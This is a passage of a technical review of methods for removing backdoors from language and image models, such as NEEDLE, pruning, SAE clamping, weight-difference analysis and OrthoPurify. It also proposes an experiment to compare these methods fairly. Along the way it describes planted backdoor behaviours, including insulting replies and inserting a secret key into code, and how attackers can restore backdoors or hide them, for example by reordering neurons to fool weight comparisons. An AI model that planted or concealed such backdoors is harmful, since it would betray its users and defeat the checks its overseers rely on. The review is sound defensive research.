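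On a dataset of 43 kinds of traffic sign, the attention version reduced the mean success rate of ten attacks to about 0.2%, with no loss of clean accuracy. The rate was 3.9% with the 2023 polarizer, 34.1% with fine-pruning and 56.8% with ANP. With about 50 clean images from CIFAR-10, the attention version reduced the mean rate to 3.5%, but clean accuracy was three points lower than with 2,500 images.

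The paper also proves that the risk the method minimizes is an upper bound on the risk from the backdoor. The proof assumes that the trigger changes the image by no more than the perturbations used in training, so it doesn't cover a large sticker or patch.

The ANP figures in these two papers need some caution, because even the same research group can get very different results from a pruning baseline. For an attack that hides its trigger in an image's low frequencies, both papers report exactly the same clean accuracy and attack success rate before any defense, but the attack success rate after ANP is 26% in the 2023 paper and 98% in the 2025 paper.

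The polarizer leaves the original backdoored layers in place, so anyone who can edit the network can restore the backdoor by removing the polarizer.

### Removing a direction from a language model

NEEDLE, the method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, edits a language model's weights to remove a backdoor. It averages the model's activations over its responses to prompts with the trigger, does the same for prompts without it, and uses the difference between the two averages as an estimate of the backdoor's direction. It also estimates four directions involved in refusing harmful requests and tries to preserve them.

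Let u be what remains of b after subtracting its projection onto those four directions. NEEDLE then changes each MLP neuron's output vector vᵢ to

vᵢ′ = vᵢ − (b·vᵢ)u / |u|²

and does the same to the attention output. Because b·u = |u|², the new vector has no component along b. Because u is perpendicular to the refusal directions, the neuron's contribution to refusal stays the same. Every neuron keeps working, and loses only the part of its output that carries the backdoor.

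The more b overlaps with the refusal subspace, the larger the edit has to be. If the cosine between b and the subspace is 0.73, the overlap in one of the Qwen models, then |u|² is about 0.47 and the edit has to be about 1.5 times as large as a plain projection. If b lay entirely within the subspace, u would be zero and the edit would be impossible.

The backdoors made the model reply "You are stupid!", refuse an ordinary request, or insert a secret key into code. NEEDLE reduced the mean attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma 3 4B and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen3 4B. The highest rate after the defense was 15.5%, for a refusal backdoor on Qwen, as one would expect when the defense is meant to preserve refusal. General ability fell by less than 1% on average.

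Preserving several refusal directions helped. For one insult backdoor on Gemma, removing b alone increased the share of harmful responses by 14 points, while the full method increased it by 6. Side effects varied a lot between backdoors. On Qwen, the share of harmful responses fell by 4 points on average, mostly because of a 28.5-point drop for one insult backdoor.

NEEDLE might do much worse on Gaperon. It estimates a direction from the model's responses, and for a trigger that switches English to French, the two sets of responses differ mainly in language, so the estimated direction would be close to French itself. Estimating the direction at the end of the prompt might avoid this, since the trigger's signal there is perpendicular to natural French in the middle layers. But NEEDLE normally edits only layers 12 onward, and Gaperon's attention heads write the signal before layer 8. Editing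 every layer of Gemma removed one backdoor completely, but increased the loss of general ability from 0.2% to 4%.

NEEDLE's reliance on the trigger is a serious limitation. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that gradient-based searches in a competition to recover triggers from Pythia language models had a recall of only about 0.16, similar to a baseline that guessed random sentences. DeCNIP's search is easier because it needs only a string that works, even if the attacker never used it.

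### Changing what a shared neuron does

Retraining can remove a backdoor from a neuron that the model needs. Take a neuron that outputs ReLU(w·h), and suppose its weights are

w = 2f + 3t

where f is a direction found in ordinary French text and t is a perpendicular direction that only the trigger produces. The neuron outputs 2 for French and 3 for the trigger. Pruning it removes both responses, but changing its weights to 2f removes only the response to the trigger.

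Ordinary retraining may never make this change. The gradient for w is a multiple of h, the neuron's input, so training on clean data only moves w along directions that occur in clean inputs. If t never occurs in them, the 3t stays in w, except that weight decay slowly shrinks it along with all other weights. Retraining can then break the backdoor only indirectly, for example by changing earlier layers or the neuron's output weights. This applies even to neurons that are often active on clean inputs. In the NEEDLE experiments, the mean attack success rate after fine-tuning on clean examples was still 69% on Gemma and 65% on Qwen.

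A defender who knows the trigger can add it to ordinary prompts and train the model to answer normally. In the same experiments, this cut the attack success rate to 1% or less for the insult and refusal backdoors, but left it at 84% to 92% for the code backdoor. The training may have rarely activated the code backdoor, which acts on coding requests, because the training prompts were general instructions.

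#### Weight differences

If the attacker fine-tuned a public model, the defender can subtract the original weights and study what changed. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break up a matrix, writes the change as

W_poisoned − W_original = σ₁q₁p₁ᵀ + σ₂q₂p₂ᵀ + …

For each term, the layer measures how much of the direction pₖ is in its input and adds that much of qₖ, scaled by σₖ, to its output. LoRA fine-tuning limits the number of terms. Zeng and colleagues used LoRA with at most 16 terms per adapted matrix to plant the backdoors in their clamping experiments.

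This suggests a way to remove a backdoor that shares parts of the model with useful behavior. A model might need both the direction that detects some Latin words and the direction that produces French, so deleting either would cause damage. Deleting only the term that reads the first and writes the second would disconnect them and leave both available for other uses. But real fine-tuning also teaches useful things, and a single term might combine them with the backdoor.

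So far, researchers have mostly used weight differences to detect backdoors. *Watch the Weights* (2025) flags suspicious prompts using the leading directions of the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights. It detected five planted backdoors perfectly, though this depended heavily on having the original model. With the fine-tuned weights alone, detection stayed perfect for two of the five models but fell to between 6% and 41% of prompts for the other three. For the worst two, this was below the false alarm rate on clean data.

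Weight differences may also help identify the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a score that requires no poisoned examples but requires clean fine-tunes of the same original model. A defender might find the trigger with a method like this and then remove the backdoor with NEEDLE. Another method, TRACE, needed examples of poisoned updates to detect trigger backdoors from weights alone. Even with those examples, it scored 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect (*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, 2026).

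Attackers can interfere with these comparisons. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes methods that translate weight differences into lists of words. The best method placed a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. An attacker can hide the backdoor from such methods by reordering the neurons within each layer. The model behaves the same, but subtracting the weights then compares unrelated neurons. Methods based on activations or outputs still work after reordering, but they can fail if the attacker trains the model not to favor the backdoor's words on clean inputs. An attacker could presumably combine this training with reordering.

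*Backdoor Vectors* (2025) defines a backdoor as the poisoned model's weights minus those of a model trained cleanly on the same task. Subtracting that difference would remove the backdoor exactly, but a defender who had the clean model could simply use it instead. A more practical option is to use a different vector that happens to weaken the backdoor. BD-VAX, a related defense from 2026, plants known backdoors in copies of the model, uses the resulting weight differences to choose which components to suppress, and then fine-tunes. The defender doesn't need the trigger, but in the NEEDLE experiments BD-VAX left mean attack success rates of 38% on Gemma and 28% on Qwen.

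Weight differences are even less useful for backdoors learned during pretraining. Gaperon learned French and its French trigger in the same training run, so there is no natural version from before the backdoor to subtract.

### Whether removed backdoors return

A permanent edit can leave much of the backdoor in place. DeCNIP's damping multiplies the chosen weights by 0.1, so someone who knew which weights it had changed could restore the backdoor by multiplying them by ten. NEEDLE stops the edited layers from writing to the backdoor's direction, but doesn't change how later layers respond to it. If further training caused any component to write in that direction again, the later layers would respond as they did before the edit.

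Experiments on image classifiers show that a backdoor can survive a defense that appears to remove it. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) reports that small extra changes to triggered images restored attacks on defended CIFAR-10 networks to nearly their original success rates. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) argues that a backdoor's features can remain even when the attack success rate is low, and proposes testing how well a repaired model resists attempts to restore the backdoor.

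The best evidence on how the choice of unit affects a removal defense comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) introduces OrthoPurify, a defense that projects out the directions a backdoor has taken over. After applying several defenses, the researchers trained the repaired models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. The attack success rate was high again after as few as 50 examples with either fine-pruning or another pruning method, but it rose much more slowly with OrthoPurify.

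They conclude that pruning suppresses the behavior but leaves the underlying structure in the weights. This is plausible, but they did not compare against a model that never had the backdoor. If such a model also learned the behavior from 50 examples, the behavior's quick return after pruning would be little evidence of what pruning had left behind. OrthoPurify might also have made the model slower to learn any new backdoor. Training on poisoned data also requires an attacker, whereas many users would only fine-tune a repaired model on their own clean data.

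### Why the 2026 results can't be ranked

DeCNIP left a mean attack success rate of 2.9%. Clamping SAE features to a pretrained model's values left 5.2% for dirty-label attacks and 7.1% for clean-label ones. Both studies used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but they measured quite different things, so DeCNIP's lower rate is not enough to conclude that neurons are the better unit.

| | DeCNIP | SAE clamping |
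|---|---|---|
| Planted behavior | Complying with harmful requests | Mostly giving the wrong label to news or reviews, plus a safety task |
| How researchers planted it | Fine-tuning or direct weight editing | Fine-tuning with dirty or clean labels |
| What counts as a successful attack | One classifier rates the answer unsafe and another confirms that it follows the request | The output matches the attacker's target |
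| What the defender gets | Harmful and harmless prompts, and a search for a trigger | A clean reference model and the inputs to protect |
| Form of the repair | A permanent weight edit | A change made while the model runs |

The attacks also started at different success rates. Attacks on Gemma worked only 30% of the time before DeCNIP, while most attacks in the clamping study started above 90%. DeCNIP cut the Gemma rate to 4.4%, so about 15% of the original success remained, compared with only 0.3% on Llama.

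Results for CROW, a baseline defense in both studies, show how much these differences matter. After CROW was applied, the mean attack success rate was 44.6% across the five models in the DeCNIP study, and 56.9% on Llama 3.1 8B. On the same base model, Zeng and colleagues report 15.6% for dirty-label attacks and 90.6% for clean-label ones. The gap remains on their safety task alone, where the averages are 13.9% and 85.2%. Results also varied by model in the NEEDLE experiments, where CROW left attack success rates of 5% on Gemma 3 4B and 63% on Qwen3 4B.

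Dividing each result by CROW's would not correct for this, because the ratio varies too much with the attack to put the two studies on the same scale. On Llama 3.1 8B, clamping to the pretrained model does about 3 times better than CROW on dirty-label attacks and 13 times better on clean-label ones.

The clamping study's tables for the older defenses list exactly the same undefended success rates for all three models, which is very unlikely for separately trained models. Those rates also differ from the ones in the clamping tables. For one safety backdoor on Llama, the undefended rate is 82.4% in one table and 61.2% in the other. So it is unclear whether clamping and the older defenses were tested on the same backdoored models.

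### An experiment that could decide it

A fair test would apply every method to the same backdoored models. Researchers could pretrain two small language models on the same bilingual text, one with poisoned examples and one without, then plant the same backdoors in the clean model by fine-tuning. This would separate the effect of when a model learns a backdoor from that of what the backdoor does. They should include at least two behaviors that probably differ in overlap, such as switching to French and producing one fixed sentence.

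Before removing anything, the researchers would use activation patching to measure spread and overlap. For spread, they could count how many neurons it takes to reproduce 90% of the trigger's effect. For overlap, they could replace those neurons' activations with their averages and measure how much performance drops on ordinary French and other tasks. They could vary spread by penalizing large changes in individual neurons during poisoning, and vary overlap by restricting the backdoor to neurons the model uses heavily on clean text, as Liu and colleagues did.

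Researchers would give each method the same clean data and run it with and without the trigger, and with and without a clean reference model. They should test neurons chosen by their effect on the output as well as by their activation, and also test clamping neurons to reference values. Random neurons and directions of similar strength would serve as controls.

The researchers should then compare the methods at equal levels of damage to the model. They would strengthen each intervention until it lowered general ability by, say, one point or raised perplexity on ordinary French by 2%, whichever came first, and then measure the attack success rate. Repeating this at several levels of damage would keep the result from depending on a single threshold. In the tests without the trigger, they would have to choose all settings using clean data or a separate backdoor they had planted themselves.

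The two explanations for pruning's failures lead to different predictions. If superposition is the main obstacle, pruning should fall further behind direction removal as spread increases, even when overlap is low. If shared machinery is the main obstacle, both methods should get worse as overlap increases, and switching from neurons to directions should help little. Weight edits might still work in that case if they can cut the trigger's connection to French without removing either.

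Finally, the researchers would fine-tune every repaired model on clean data and check whether the backdoor returns. They would also train copies of each repaired model, and the model that never had the backdoor, on increasing numbers of poisoned examples. If a repaired model relearned the behavior much faster than the other model learned it, the defense would have left part of the backdoor in place.
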